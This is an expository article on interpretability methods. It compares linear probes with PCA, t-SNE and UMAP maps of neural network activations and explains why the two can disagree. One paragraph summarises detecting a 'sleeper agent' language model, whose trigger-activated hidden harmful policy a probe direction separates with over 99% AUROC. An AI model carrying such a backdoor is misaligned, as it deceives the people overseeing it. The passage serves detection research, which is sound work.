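# Combining linear probes with nonlinear embeddings of neural network activations

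## What a linear probe reads and what a nonlinear map draws

A neural network turns each input into a series of long lists of numbers, which researchers commonly examine in two ways. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If its accuracy is high, the numbers encode tense in a form that a simple rule can pick out. A nonlinear embedding method, such as t-SNE or UMAP, draws the inputs as points on a scatter plot and places inputs with similar numbers close together. Researchers often use both methods on the same network, but they run them separately, so the plot may not show what the probe found. Combining the two means drawing a plot whose layout has a known relation to the probe.

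### Activations

An activation, written h, is the vector that a network computes at one layer and one position for one input. In a language model, the positions are tokens, which are words or word fragments. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector called the residual stream, which passes from block to block. A single sentence therefore produces many activations, so a researcher has to specify where in the network an activation comes from.

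In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) recorded six vectors per block for every token: the outputs of the two normalisation steps, the attention component and the MLP, and the residual stream after each of the two additions. They ran GPT-2 Large on 128 book passages of 1,024 tokens each and LLaMa-7B on 64 passages of 2,048 tokens each, which gave 131,072 activations per model at every capture point. Each LLaMa-7B activation has 4,096 entries.

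Studying a property of a whole sentence requires one vector per sentence, so the researcher either takes a single token's activation (usually the last) or averages over tokens, known as pooling. Ning and colleagues also average over samples or layers to remove one source of variation, and they sometimes rescale every vector to unit length. Rescaling helps because the first token's activation vector in both of their models is far longer than the others, and a few such outliers can hide the structure among the remaining points. Each of these choices changes the data, so a probe fitted to raw activations and a map drawn from rescaled ones describe different datasets.

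### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general scheme as training a classifier to predict a linguistic property from a model's representations. The name "probe" for the linear version comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who likened probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. The network itself stays frozen, meaning that its own weights do not change while the probe trains. For a yes-or-no property with label y (1 or 0), the probe computes

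s = w·h + b

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

where w is a vector with as many entries as h, b is a single number, and P is the predicted probability that y = 1. The number s is the probe score and w is the probe direction. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average over the training examples of the logistic loss,

−[ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ].

The loss is near zero when P is close to the true label and grows without limit as P approaches the wrong one. For a property with several classes, the probe has one weight vector and one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. These weight vectors span the probe subspace. As Alain and Bengio point out, the training problem is convex, so the optimiser can't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

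Geometrically, s/‖w‖ is the signed distance of an activation h from the flat boundary between "yes" and "no". Adding to h any vector perpendicular to w doesn't change the score. Each activation has 4,096 entries, so two activations can differ along 4,095 independent directions and still have the same score. Probe-readable structure consists of the differences among activations that do show up in the scores.

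In so many dimensions, accuracy on the training examples means very little. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and a bias can fit any labelling of 4,097 points in general position. Researchers therefore report accuracy on held-out examples, which were not used to train the probe and whose labels were not used to build a map. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the probes' validation error fell almost steadily from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block. Later layers cannot contain more information about the image than earlier ones, since they compute everything from them. The error therefore fell because the information became easier for a linear rule to use, not because there was more of it. Even random layers can help. In a small untrained network for handwritten digits, probe error dropped from 8% to 2%.

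Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a probe's good held-out accuracy shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. The network may never use the information, and the probe may have picked up a correlate of the property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

A linear probe's score often carries more information than its yes-or-no answer, because a single threshold discards the ranking of inputs on either side of it. Barez and colleagues recount an experiment on a "sleeper agent", a language model with a hidden harmful policy that a trigger in the prompt switches on. The experimenters averaged the activations for each of two small sets of contrasting prompts, used the difference between the averages as their direction, and projected new activations onto it. The scores separated triggered from untriggered inputs with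 an AUROC above 99%, meaning a random triggered input outscored a random untriggered one more than 99 times in 100.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is usually the first method tried for plotting activations. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on, and plots each activation by its coordinates along the first two or three. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, note that no other linear projection to the same number of dimensions keeps more of the variance. The share kept may still be very small. In their example, which represented 485,900 paragraphs of Simple English Wikipedia as 768-entry vectors from a language model, two components held 6.6% of the variance. The PCA plot was a blur,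 while t-SNE and UMAP showed distinct clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. Analysts also use PCA as a preliminary step, keeping some tens or hundreds of components and passing them to a nonlinear method.

### t-SNE

Unlike PCA, which keeps directions, t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) keeps neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, converted the distances between data points into probabilities of being neighbours, then searched for a two-dimensional layout that gives similar probabilities.

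The calculation begins in activation space. Around each activation hᵢ the algorithm centres a Gaussian bell curve of width σᵢ, and it gives every other activation hⱼ the probability

p(j|i) = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖hᵢ − hₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over every k except i. Close points get nearly all the probability and distant ones get almost none.

The width σᵢ differs for each point, and the user controls it through one setting, the perplexity, defined as 2 to the power H, where H is the entropy in bits of the probabilities around hᵢ. Probability spread evenly over 30 points has a perplexity of 30, so the setting works as a soft count of neighbours. Typical values lie between 5 and 50. The algorithm searches for the σᵢ that produces the chosen perplexity, which makes the bell narrow in crowded regions and wide in sparse ones. A tight group and a loose group can therefore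 look about the same size. The algorithm then averages the two directions of each pair and divides by n, the number of activations, to get pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

On the map, where activation hᵢ has the position zᵢ, the algorithm computes a matching set of probabilities with a different curve:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + ‖zₖ − zₗ‖²)⁻¹,

with the sum over all pairs of distinct points. This is a Student t-distribution, whose tails fall away much more slowly than a Gaussian's. The reason for the switch is lack of room. Ten dimensions can hold eleven points all equally far from one another, and a plane can hold only three. With the heavier tail, points at a moderate distance in activation space can sit much further apart on the map at no great cost, and gaps can open between clusters.

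Finally the algorithm moves the points to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ).

This loss penalises separating true neighbours more heavily than placing unrelated activations together. Suppose a pair of true neighbours has p = 0.01 and the map places them so far apart that q = 0.001. The pair adds 0.01 × ln 10, about 0.023, to the total. If the values are swapped, so that the map places two unrelated activations close together, their own term is slightly negative. The error raises the loss only because the probability assigned to that pair is taken from other pairs. Closeness on a t-SNE map is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

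Van der Maaten and Hinton tried t-SNE on 6,000 images of handwritten digits, which they first compressed to 30 dimensions with PCA. The map separated the ten digits almost perfectly. In a larger run, which used 60,000 images to compute the neighbour probabilities, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest point had an error rate of 5.13% on the two-dimensional map and 5.75% on the original pixels. The method did not use the labels to place the points, but it separated the digits because images of the same digit were already neighbours. In a collection of face photographs, however, it split some people's ten pictures into two clusters, usually when the head was turned or the person wore glasses in some of the pictures.

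### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also works from neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive it from topology, but also describe it more plainly as building a weighted graph and then laying it out in the plane.

To build the graph, UMAP finds the k nearest neighbours of each activation. Writing ρᵢ for the distance from hᵢ to its very nearest neighbour, it gives the link from i to each neighbour j the weight

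μ(i→j) = exp(−(‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ).

The nearest neighbour always gets weight 1, and the algorithm picks σᵢ so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Activations outside the k nearest get weight 0. The algorithm then combines the weights in the two directions into one: μᵢⱼ = μ(i→j) + μ(j→i) − μ(i→j)·μ(j→i).

For the layout, the similarity of two map positions is νᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + α‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖^(2β)), where α and β are constants that follow from a setting called min_dist, the closest that points should pack together. The published objective is a cross-entropy over all pairs,

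−Σ [ μᵢⱼ log νᵢⱼ + (1 − μᵢⱼ) log(1 − νᵢⱼ) ].

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. Computing every repulsion would take too long on a large dataset, so the program samples a link, pulls its two ends together, and pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points. The number of neighbours, k, affects the result most. Small values bring out fine detail and large values the broad arrangement. McInnes and colleagues regard min_dist as essentially a matter of appearance.

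The sampling shortcut changes the objective. *On UMAP's true loss function* (Damrich and Hamprecht, 2021) derives the loss that UMAP minimises on average. The repulsion between an unlinked pair should have weight 1, but its effective weight is (dᵢ + dⱼ)m / 2n, where m is the number of random points per sampled link and dᵢ, the total weight of the links at point i, is typically close to log₂ k. With k = 15, m = 5 and 10,000 activations, that comes to about 0.002. Damrich and Hamprecht also gave UMAP 1,000 points spread evenly over a ring in the plane and started the layout from the correct answer. UMAP squeezed the width of the ring almost to a line. They conclude that the map mostly reproduces which points are neighbours, and that the carefully computed weights μᵢⱼ hardly matter. If that is right, the map poorly preserves graded differences within a neighbourhood, and a probe score is often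 such a difference.

De Bodt and colleagues explain that UMAP has stronger attraction than t-SNE and draws tighter clusters. The two methods belong to the same family, though, and lose much of the same information. Their axes have no meaning, and long distances on their maps mean little. Both objectives are non-convex, so a different starting layout can give a different map. McInnes and colleagues add that UMAP can find structure in pure noise and that small noisy samples need particular care. In their standard form, neither method gives a formula for placing a new activation on the map, whereas a probe can score one with a single dot product.

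With ordinary Euclidean distance, both methods use only the distances between activations. Rotating all the activations together leaves those distances unchanged, so neither method treats any direction, including w, differently from the others. Neither method uses labels by default, though supervised variants exist.

### The usual workflow, and the gap in it

In practice a study that uses both tools tends to go like this:

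1. Collect activations at a chosen layer and position, with a label for each input.
2. Train a linear probe on some of them and report its accuracy on the rest.
3. Run t-SNE or UMAP on the activations, often after rescaling them or compressing them with PCA.
4. Colour the points by label and print the picture beside the accuracy.

The labels are used only to colour the points, after the map has fixed their positions. Without further work, separated colours don't confirm the probe and mixed colours don't cast doubt on it, though readers will naturally make both inferences. The probe and the map optimise different objectives. The probe's logistic loss contains w, b, the activations and the labels, but no map positions. t-SNE and UMAP choose map positions using the distances between activations, and their objectives include no labels, probe scores or probe weights. Running either optimisation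 for longer, or on more data, therefore does nothing to make the results agree.

One identity shows where they part. Let rᵢ be what remains of hᵢ after subtracting its component along w. Then for any two activations

‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² = (sᵢ − sⱼ)² / ‖w‖² + ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖².

The probe depends only on the first term. The neighbour calculations depend only on the sum, and the second term covers every direction except the probe's. Where the score difference makes up a large share of typical distances, a map will show the property without any adjustment. Where the share is small, the other directions determine which points are neighbours, and the map can fail to show a property that the probe reads well. De Bodt and colleagues make the general point that preserving high-dimensional structure can conflict with separating chosen classes of labels when the most prominent structure has some other source.

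An analyst can combine a linear probe with a map in three ways. The most direct is to plot the probe's own coordinates instead of trying to preserve neighbourhoods, so that one axis is the score w·h + b. The second is to keep the nonlinear method but use the probe to change its input distances, or use the probe's training labels to help place the points. The third is to remove the component that the probe reads, by replacing each h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²)w, and map the rest. All three produce a probe-conditioned map, which is a map whose construction uses a probe's weights, scores or training labels.

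## Why a probe and a separately drawn map can disagree

A separately drawn map can hide a property that the probe detects. It can also show islands, groups of points surrounded by empty space, that are far less separate in activation space than they look. Either error can occur even when the probe is sound, the mapping program has converged and the analyst has chosen sensible settings.

### A property that the probe reads and the map hides

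Suppose each activation has 1,000 dimensions and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed. Twenty coordinates have variance 100, and the other 980 have variance 1. The class means differ by 4 in one of the low-variance coordinates and are equal in all the others.

For data like these the best linear probe has the direction

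w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₀ and μ₁ are the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix within a class. The loud coordinates get no weight, because the averages don't differ there, and the probe uses only the one quiet coordinate that matters. Each class average lies 2 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, so a threshold at the midpoint classifies 97.7% of activations correctly.

t-SNE and UMAP work from distances, to which every coordinate contributes. For two activations of the same class, the squared difference along a coordinate with variance v averages 2v. The mean squared distance is therefore

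2 × (20 × 100 + 980 × 1) = 5,960.

For two activations of different classes, the gap between the averages adds 4² = 16, which makes 5,976. But squared distances vary a great deal from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about

√[8 × (20 × 100² + 980 × 1²)] ≈ 1,268.

Whether two points share a class thus shifts the squared distance between them by little more than a hundredth of a standard deviation. A random same-class pair is closer together than a random mixed pair about 50.4% of the time.

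Those figures describe typical pairs, whereas a neighbour graph uses only the closest pairs, for which class matters slightly more. With 10,000 activations and 15 neighbours each, about 52% of an activation's neighbours belong to its own class. A majority vote among them would predict the class correctly about 57% of the time. Even a map that reproduced these neighbourhoods perfectly would show the two colours mixed throughout, so a better layout algorithm wouldn't separate them.

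PCA misses the class for a similar reason. Over both classes together, the informative coordinate has a variance of 5, of which 1 comes from variation within each class and 4 from the gap between the class averages. Each loud coordinate has a variance of 100. Sampling error aside, the top 20 principal components therefore contain no information about the class, although they account for 67% of the variance.

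Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance does not help much either. It removes the advantage of the high-variance coordinates, but 999 coordinates unrelated to the class still contribute to every distance, and the class difference rises only to about 0.04 standard deviations. The analyst needs to know which direction to favour. A probe can supply that direction, w, and the analyst can then, for instance, stretch distances along it.

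Statisticians have known about this weakness of PCA for decades. *Dimension reduction for model-based clustering* (2015) repeats Chang's 1983 example, using 300 simulated points from two clusters in 15 dimensions. A plot of the first two principal components doesn't reveal the clusters, because their separation involves the first and last components. A single direction taken from a fitted mixture model separates them clearly.

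PCA does work when the classes are round, meaning equally spread in all directions. *Isotropic PCA and Affine-Invariant Clustering* (2008) credits Vempala and Wang with showing that, for k such Gaussian classes, the top k components contain the class averages. In the example above, setting all 1,000 variances to 1 would make the class coordinate the first component. The paper's hard case is a pair of "parallel pancakes", two Gaussians that are narrow in one direction and separated along it.

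### Loud and quiet properties in trained networks

This matters mainly because some of the properties a network uses can account for much more of the variance in its activations than others. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that classifies its inputs by two features, one easy to compute and one hard. A linear output layer reads both features from the penultimate layer, but the easy feature accounted for over 50% of that layer's variance and the hard one for only about 5%.

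*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes multilayer perceptrons trained on one hard feature, whether a sum is odd or even, together with one to four easy features. With two easy features, even the third principal component represented the easy features, and the hard feature appeared only in the fourth, so a plot of the first two or three components would have missed it. In a related test, deleting the top components had little effect on predictions of the hard feature, because those components represented the easy feature.

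These tasks were designed to contrast easy and hard features, so their percentages don't apply to language models. But they show that a network can depend on a property that accounts for little of the variance in its activations. The 2024 paper suggests that in a network with hundreds or thousands of features, the easy ones would probably obscure some of the important hard ones in any typical visualisation.

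### Language identity in the directions that PCA discards

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) gives the clearest evidence from language models. The study covers 21 multilingual base models from five families, with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to cluster in a narrow cone, with their variance concentrated in a few directions.

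The data were 1,012 sentences, each in the same ten languages. At every layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to name the language, using 80% of the data for training and the rest for testing. They trained it on three versions of the activations:

- the full vector
- the main subspace, meaning the smallest set of principal components that holds 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two
- the remainder, meaning all the other components

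The probe on the full vector scored at least 0.96 at every layer of every model. The other two probes' results varied widely between families. The table's accuracies are from the middle layers, and its component counts are from the layer where each model's languages overlap most on the researchers' measures.

| Models | Entries per activation | Components in main subspace | Accuracy, main subspace | Accuracy, remainder |
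|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 1.1B to 7.1B | 1,536–4,096 | 2 | about 0.09 | 0.99 or more |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 1,024–5,120 | 2 | about 0.09 | 0.99 or more |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 2,048 | 2 | about 0.09 | 0.99 or more |
| OPT, 125M to 6.7B | 768–4,096 | 464–3,477 | close to full vector | low |
| XGLM, 564M to 7.5B | 1,024–4,096 | 699–3,306 | close to full vector | low |

With ten languages, chance is 0.10. In the first three rows, the probe did no better than chance on the directions with 98% of the variance, but it identified the language almost perfectly from the directions with the last 2%. (The paper's main text gives a slightly wider range for the remainder, 96–99%.) The effect covered a large part of each network, including layers 7 to 19 of the 30 in BLOOM-7.1B. In the smallest BLOOM model, with 560 million parameters, the score in the main subspace fell only partway, to 0.77.

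The contrast with OPT and XGLM needs care because "main subspace" describes very different objects. It has only 2 of 4,096 dimensions in Qwen3-8B but 3,477 of 4,096 in OPT-6.7B, so it is unsurprising that OPT-6.7B's retains information about language. The model families distribute their variance differently, so PCA discards different information in each when it keeps a fixed percentage of the variance. A linear classifier can separate ten groups in two dimensions if they lie around a ring, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't explain the failure in Qwen3-8B's plane. A few extreme vectors may make those two directions dominant. Ning and colleagues found such vectors at the first token in the models they mapped, but it is unknown whether they also occur here.

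The loss of language information had already made one published measure misleading. The measure keeps the components with 98% of the variance, fits one Gaussian to each language, and counts the tokens that fit another language's Gaussian better than their own. Qwen3-8B scores 0.90, which looks like extensive sharing between languages. Holmström and colleagues argue that at these layers the score only describes how the Gaussians behave in a plane that no longer contains the language information. XGLM-4.5B scores 0.03, about the same as the mostly English OPT, although XGLM transfers skills between languages far better.

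Another of their measures shows that neighbours and probes can disagree even without PCA. It finds each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine similarity between the full vectors, then scores how thoroughly the languages mix. SmolLM3 reaches 0.70. The score's formula implies that, at this value, more than half of the tokens, averaged over languages, have at least three other languages among their five neighbours. Yet the linear probe on the full vector identifies the language with at least 0.96 accuracy at every layer. A map that preserved those neighbourhoods would mix the languages together, and a reader could easily conclude that the model doesn't distinguish them.

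### Running PCA before UMAP

Running PCA before UMAP saves computing time and removes noise, but it can also discard information about the property being studied, and the share of variance kept is a poor guide to whether that has happened. In the middle layers of Qwen3-8B, keeping 98% of the variance would leave only two coordinates per activation, from which a linear probe can't distinguish Arabic from Chinese. UMAP cannot restore the missing information. Keeping a fixed number of components, such as 50, would retain 48 more directions, but the analyst would still have to check whether those include the language directions.

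An easy way to check whether PCA has discarded the property is to train the same probe on the PCA output and compare its held-out accuracy with that of the probe on the full activations. If the accuracy drops, PCA has removed information that the linear probe was using, and the analyst can keep more components or skip PCA.

The map can still hide the property even if the probe stays accurate after PCA. In the 1,000-dimension example, 50 components would include the informative coordinate, and a probe on them would still be right 97.7% of the time. But the mean squared distance would be 4,060 within a class and 4,076 between classes, with a standard deviation of about 1,265. PCA would have removed 950 irrelevant directions but kept the high-variance ones, which would still determine which points are neighbours.

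The same reasoning limits what an analyst can conclude from a plot of the principal components themselves. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) makes a language model's wrong answers easier to detect. In part of the study, they used linear probes to predict from the activations whether an answer was correct, with mixed results. After one kind of fine-tuning, the AUROC for LLaMA-3.2-3B rose from 0.81 to 0.86 on the TriviaQA questions but fell from 0.75 to 0.72 on the NQ-Open questions.

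Hu and colleagues' PCA plots showed no clearer separation between right and wrong answers after fine-tuning, and in some cases less. They do not take this as evidence that the answers are inseparable, because the top two components hold only a small fraction of the variance. They base their claim on the probe, which used all 3,072 entries of each LLaMA activation, and they are right to trust it over the plots on a question about linear separability. The probe's AUROC of 0.81 also means that the two groups overlap considerably along its axis, so even a map that showed the property faithfully would not have shown two cleanly separated clusters.

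### Islands that exaggerate the separation

The opposite error is to infer a wide gap in the activations from a wide gap on the map. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the strength of the clustering cannot be inferred from a t-SNE plot. Earlier theory gives the inference some support, since t-SNE provably shows clusters that are round and well separated in the data.

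Their argument begins with a simple property of the t-SNE formula. Add the same constant C to every squared distance between activations. Each term in the neighbour probabilities becomes

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) × exp(−d² / 2σ²).

For a given activation, the first factor is the same for every possible neighbour, so it cancels when the formula divides by the sum. The neighbour probabilities don't change, so the loss and its minima don't either.

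We can construct data with the enlarged distances by moving each activation √(C/2) along a new axis of its own. This increases every squared distance by exactly C. If points in the same cluster were originally 1 apart and points in different clusters 10 apart, then C = 10,000 makes those distances about 100.005 and 100.499. Distances within and between clusters are now almost equal in relative terms, but the pictures t-SNE can produce are exactly the same as before.

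Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the dataset's score is the average over all points. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means almost none. In the example above, the score falls from 0.9 to about 0.005.

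They prove that for any dataset whose clusters each contain more than one point, and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is a second dataset that has the same stationary maps at every perplexity but a silhouette score ε times the original. (A map is stationary if the gradient of the loss is zero, which is where the optimiser comes to rest.) In a corollary, they show that one map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is optimal for a series of datasets whose own scores run from nearly 1 down to nearly 0.

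The paper also includes such an "impostor" for a real dataset of 2,638 blood cells. The two t-SNE maps were hard to tell apart, although the impostor's clusters were much weaker. Both datasets had the same ranking of distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours in the same order. The map correctly showed which cells were near each other, but not how much nearer they were than other cells.

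High-dimensional activations can come close to this construction without deliberate tampering, because independent variation in many directions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. In the 1,000-dimension example, the quiet coordinates add about 1,960 to each squared distance, give or take 89. The invariance can be useful because it lets t-SNE discount that kind of noise, but it also means that a reader can't use the size of a gap to measure separation.

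A probe can also work well when the silhouette score is low. Moving each activation along its own new axis can lower the score by adding distance between every pair of activations, but it leaves their original coordinates unchanged, so a probe that used those coordinates works as well as before. The width of the gap on a map therefore can't replace the probe's accuracy or margin, which matters for published claims that a map confirms a probe.

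The exact result applies to t-SNE without PCA. When Bergam and colleagues applied PCA first, the invariance was no longer perfect, but they still found datasets with similar maps and very different cluster strengths. UMAP also gave qualitatively similar maps for the blood cells and the impostor, though the clusters were in different positions.

Tuononen, Vu and colleagues (2025) found a related problem with real activations when they used UMAP to prepare data for clustering rather than to draw a map. In *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers*, they studied a network that decodes radio signals. They used UMAP to reduce the activations at one of its later layers to five dimensions, then ran a clustering program, which returned 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. Without UMAP, the same program returned 139 clusters,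 which were easier to interpret because some corresponded to very strong or very weak signals. It also assigned fewer samples to clusters, about 19,000 compared with 24,000.

The researchers suspect that UMAP split a continuous structure into pieces. They could not confirm this because they had no independent record of the correct clusters, but their analysis of an earlier layer is consistent with it. They found no strong clusters in that layer's activations, and nearly all the samples fell into one large group. The layer's two-dimensional UMAP plot showed a continuous band that followed the signal-to-noise ratio. UMAP can apparently display a gradual property well at one layer and still produce dubious islands at another.

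### Small changes that redraw the map

The second main theorem of Bergam and colleagues shows that nearly identical datasets can have very different t-SNE maps. For any two stationary t-SNE maps with the same number of points, and any tolerance ε > 0, there are two datasets such that the first map is stationary for one, the second map is stationary for the other, and the datasets' corresponding squared distances agree to within a factor of 1 ± ε. In their demonstration with 200 points that were all almost equally far from one another, changing the squared distances by at most 1% produced very different maps. UMAP was also unstable on the same data.

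This can happen under carefully chosen changes, but ordinary noise won't necessarily rearrange every map. The risk is greatest when all the distances are nearly equal, as they often are in high-dimensional data. The distances in the 1,000-dimension example are less uniform than that, because its 20 high-variance directions make the squared distances vary by about 21% of their mean. If all 1,000 variances were 1, the figure would be about 4.5%.

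Adding a single point can also hide clusters in a t-SNE map. In one experiment, t-SNE separated 400 points drawn from two Gaussians in 2,000 dimensions. After one point was added at the average of all the others, the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot barely changed. In so many dimensions, the random variation of both points adds to the squared distance between any two ordinary points. The central point has almost no such variation, so its squared distance to an ordinary point is only about half as large. It therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset, and t-SNE pulled the other points together around it.

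The effect also appeared in 2,225 BBC news articles, represented as 1,024-entry vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 such points could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE map by topic. UMAP reacted less to a single added point, but several could considerably change the shapes of its clusters. The articles' own vectors had not changed, so any probe already trained on them would have given every article the same score as before.

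## Choosing and checking the probe directions

A probe-conditioned map inherits its probe's faults, and good held-out accuracy doesn't rule them out. Many directions can separate the same two classes about equally well, and each one gives a different map. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026) fits several linear probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine requests for information in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On questions from Reddit, the difference between the two class averages gave a direction almost as accurate, by AUROC, as the one from logistic regression, but the two directions were about 60 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.5). When each direction was used to rank the questions from most to least rhetorical, the top fifths of the two rankings shared only about 40% of their questions, compared with the 20% expected from unrelated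 rankings.

### Four ways to fit a direction

The simplest choice is the difference of class means, w = μ₁ − μ₀. It estimates how the average activation moves when the property changes, and it needs no optimiser.

Logistic regression fits the direction that best predicts the label. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ and means μ₀ and μ₁, with unlimited data it finds the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), as Marks and Tegmark prove in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). If a flat boundary separates the training classes perfectly, no finite weights minimise the unpenalised loss. Gradient descent then turns the probe towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary.

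Least squares minimises the squared difference between the score and the label. With labels of 0 and 1, it also gives the direction Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), computed from the sample means and covariance. Unlike logistic regression, it can handle numerical targets, such as a year of birth. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty, λ‖w‖², on large weights.

The difference of means and Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) point the same way when activations vary equally in every direction within each class. They can point in different directions when another feature varies within the classes along a direction that isn't perpendicular to the property's. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a network that represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, at an oblique angle to the first. Logistic regression tilts w to cancel the interference from the second feature. The tilted direction predicts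 the labels better, but it is no longer the direction the network uses to represent truth.

Marks and Tegmark tested which probe directions the network responds to. They trained probes on true and false statements about the locations of cities, then shifted the activations of LLaMA-2 models along each probe direction while the models judged translations of Spanish words. A score of 0 means that the shift had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 for turning false to true and 0.19 for true to false, while the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and 0.90. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference.

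Some of that gap may come from the size of the shifts. Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that it changed the probe's score for the average false statement to its score for the average true one. Under that rule, the logistic shift is the projection of μ₁ − μ₀ onto w, which is always shorter than the difference-of-means shift. The advantage of the difference of means also nearly disappeared in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data raised the logistic scores in the smaller model to 0.33 and 0.52.

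The difference of means can fail badly when the property is quiet. In the earlier 1,000-dimension example, with 5,000 activations per class, sampling error gives each of the 20 loud coordinates a spurious difference of about 0.2. The score multiplies each of these differences by a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, so the loud coordinates supply 80 of the score's within-class variance of about 96. As a result, the difference of means classifies only about 79% of new activations correctly, while least squares on the same sample gets about 97%.

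### The weight on each principal direction

A short derivation shows how ridge regression relates to the other fits. Take the principal directions of the activations. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of activation j along one of them and fⱼ the target value, with the averages already subtracted from both. Coordinates along different principal directions are uncorrelated, so the ridge objective splits into a separate problem for each direction:

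minimise Σ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ zⱼ² + λ) = Σ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples, n, gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n).

With λ = 0 this is least squares. As λ grows, the variance in the denominator matters less, until the weights are proportional to the covariances. For a two-class label, the vector of covariances is a multiple of μ₁ − μ₀. A very strong ridge penalty therefore turns a least-squares probe into a difference of means, and moderate penalties give directions between the two.

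*Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses the formula to explain why unpenalised probes can put large weights on irrelevant directions. In a finite sample of size n, even an irrelevant direction has some covariance with the target, typically about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z is the standard deviation of the direction and σ_f that of the target. Least squares divides this covariance by σ_z², so the weight is about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z approaches zero.

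With 8,000 examples and a target of variance 1, a direction with variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a least-squares weight of 0.25. An unrelated direction with variance 0.0001 gets a weight of about 1.1 by chance, more than four times as large. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 adds 10,000/8,000 = 1.25 to the variance in each weight's denominator, which lowers the first weight to 0.19 and the second to about 0.0001.

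The training loss can be low despite this problem, because weights that reflect chance correlations still help fit the training examples. With 4,096 directions and 8,000 training examples, least squares would account for about 51% of the training variance of a target made of random numbers.

### Least-squares directions that the network ignores

Emneby and colleagues tested the prediction on two networks. One was a four-layer toy transformer that other researchers had trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states. The ideal prediction for such a sequence depends on the probability of each state given the sequence so far, and the probes read those probabilities. The other was Llama-2-7B, where the probes read the birth years of 8,000 people from the layer-8 activation at the last token of each person's name.

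Changing an activation along a good probe direction should change what the network predicts. To test this in Llama, the researchers replaced the component of one person's activation along the probe direction with the same component from a second person's activation. They then measured the intervention loss, which is the squared error between the decade the model predicted and the second person's actual decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by optimising the result of such interventions, regardless of how well the direction decodes the property.

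| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
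| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

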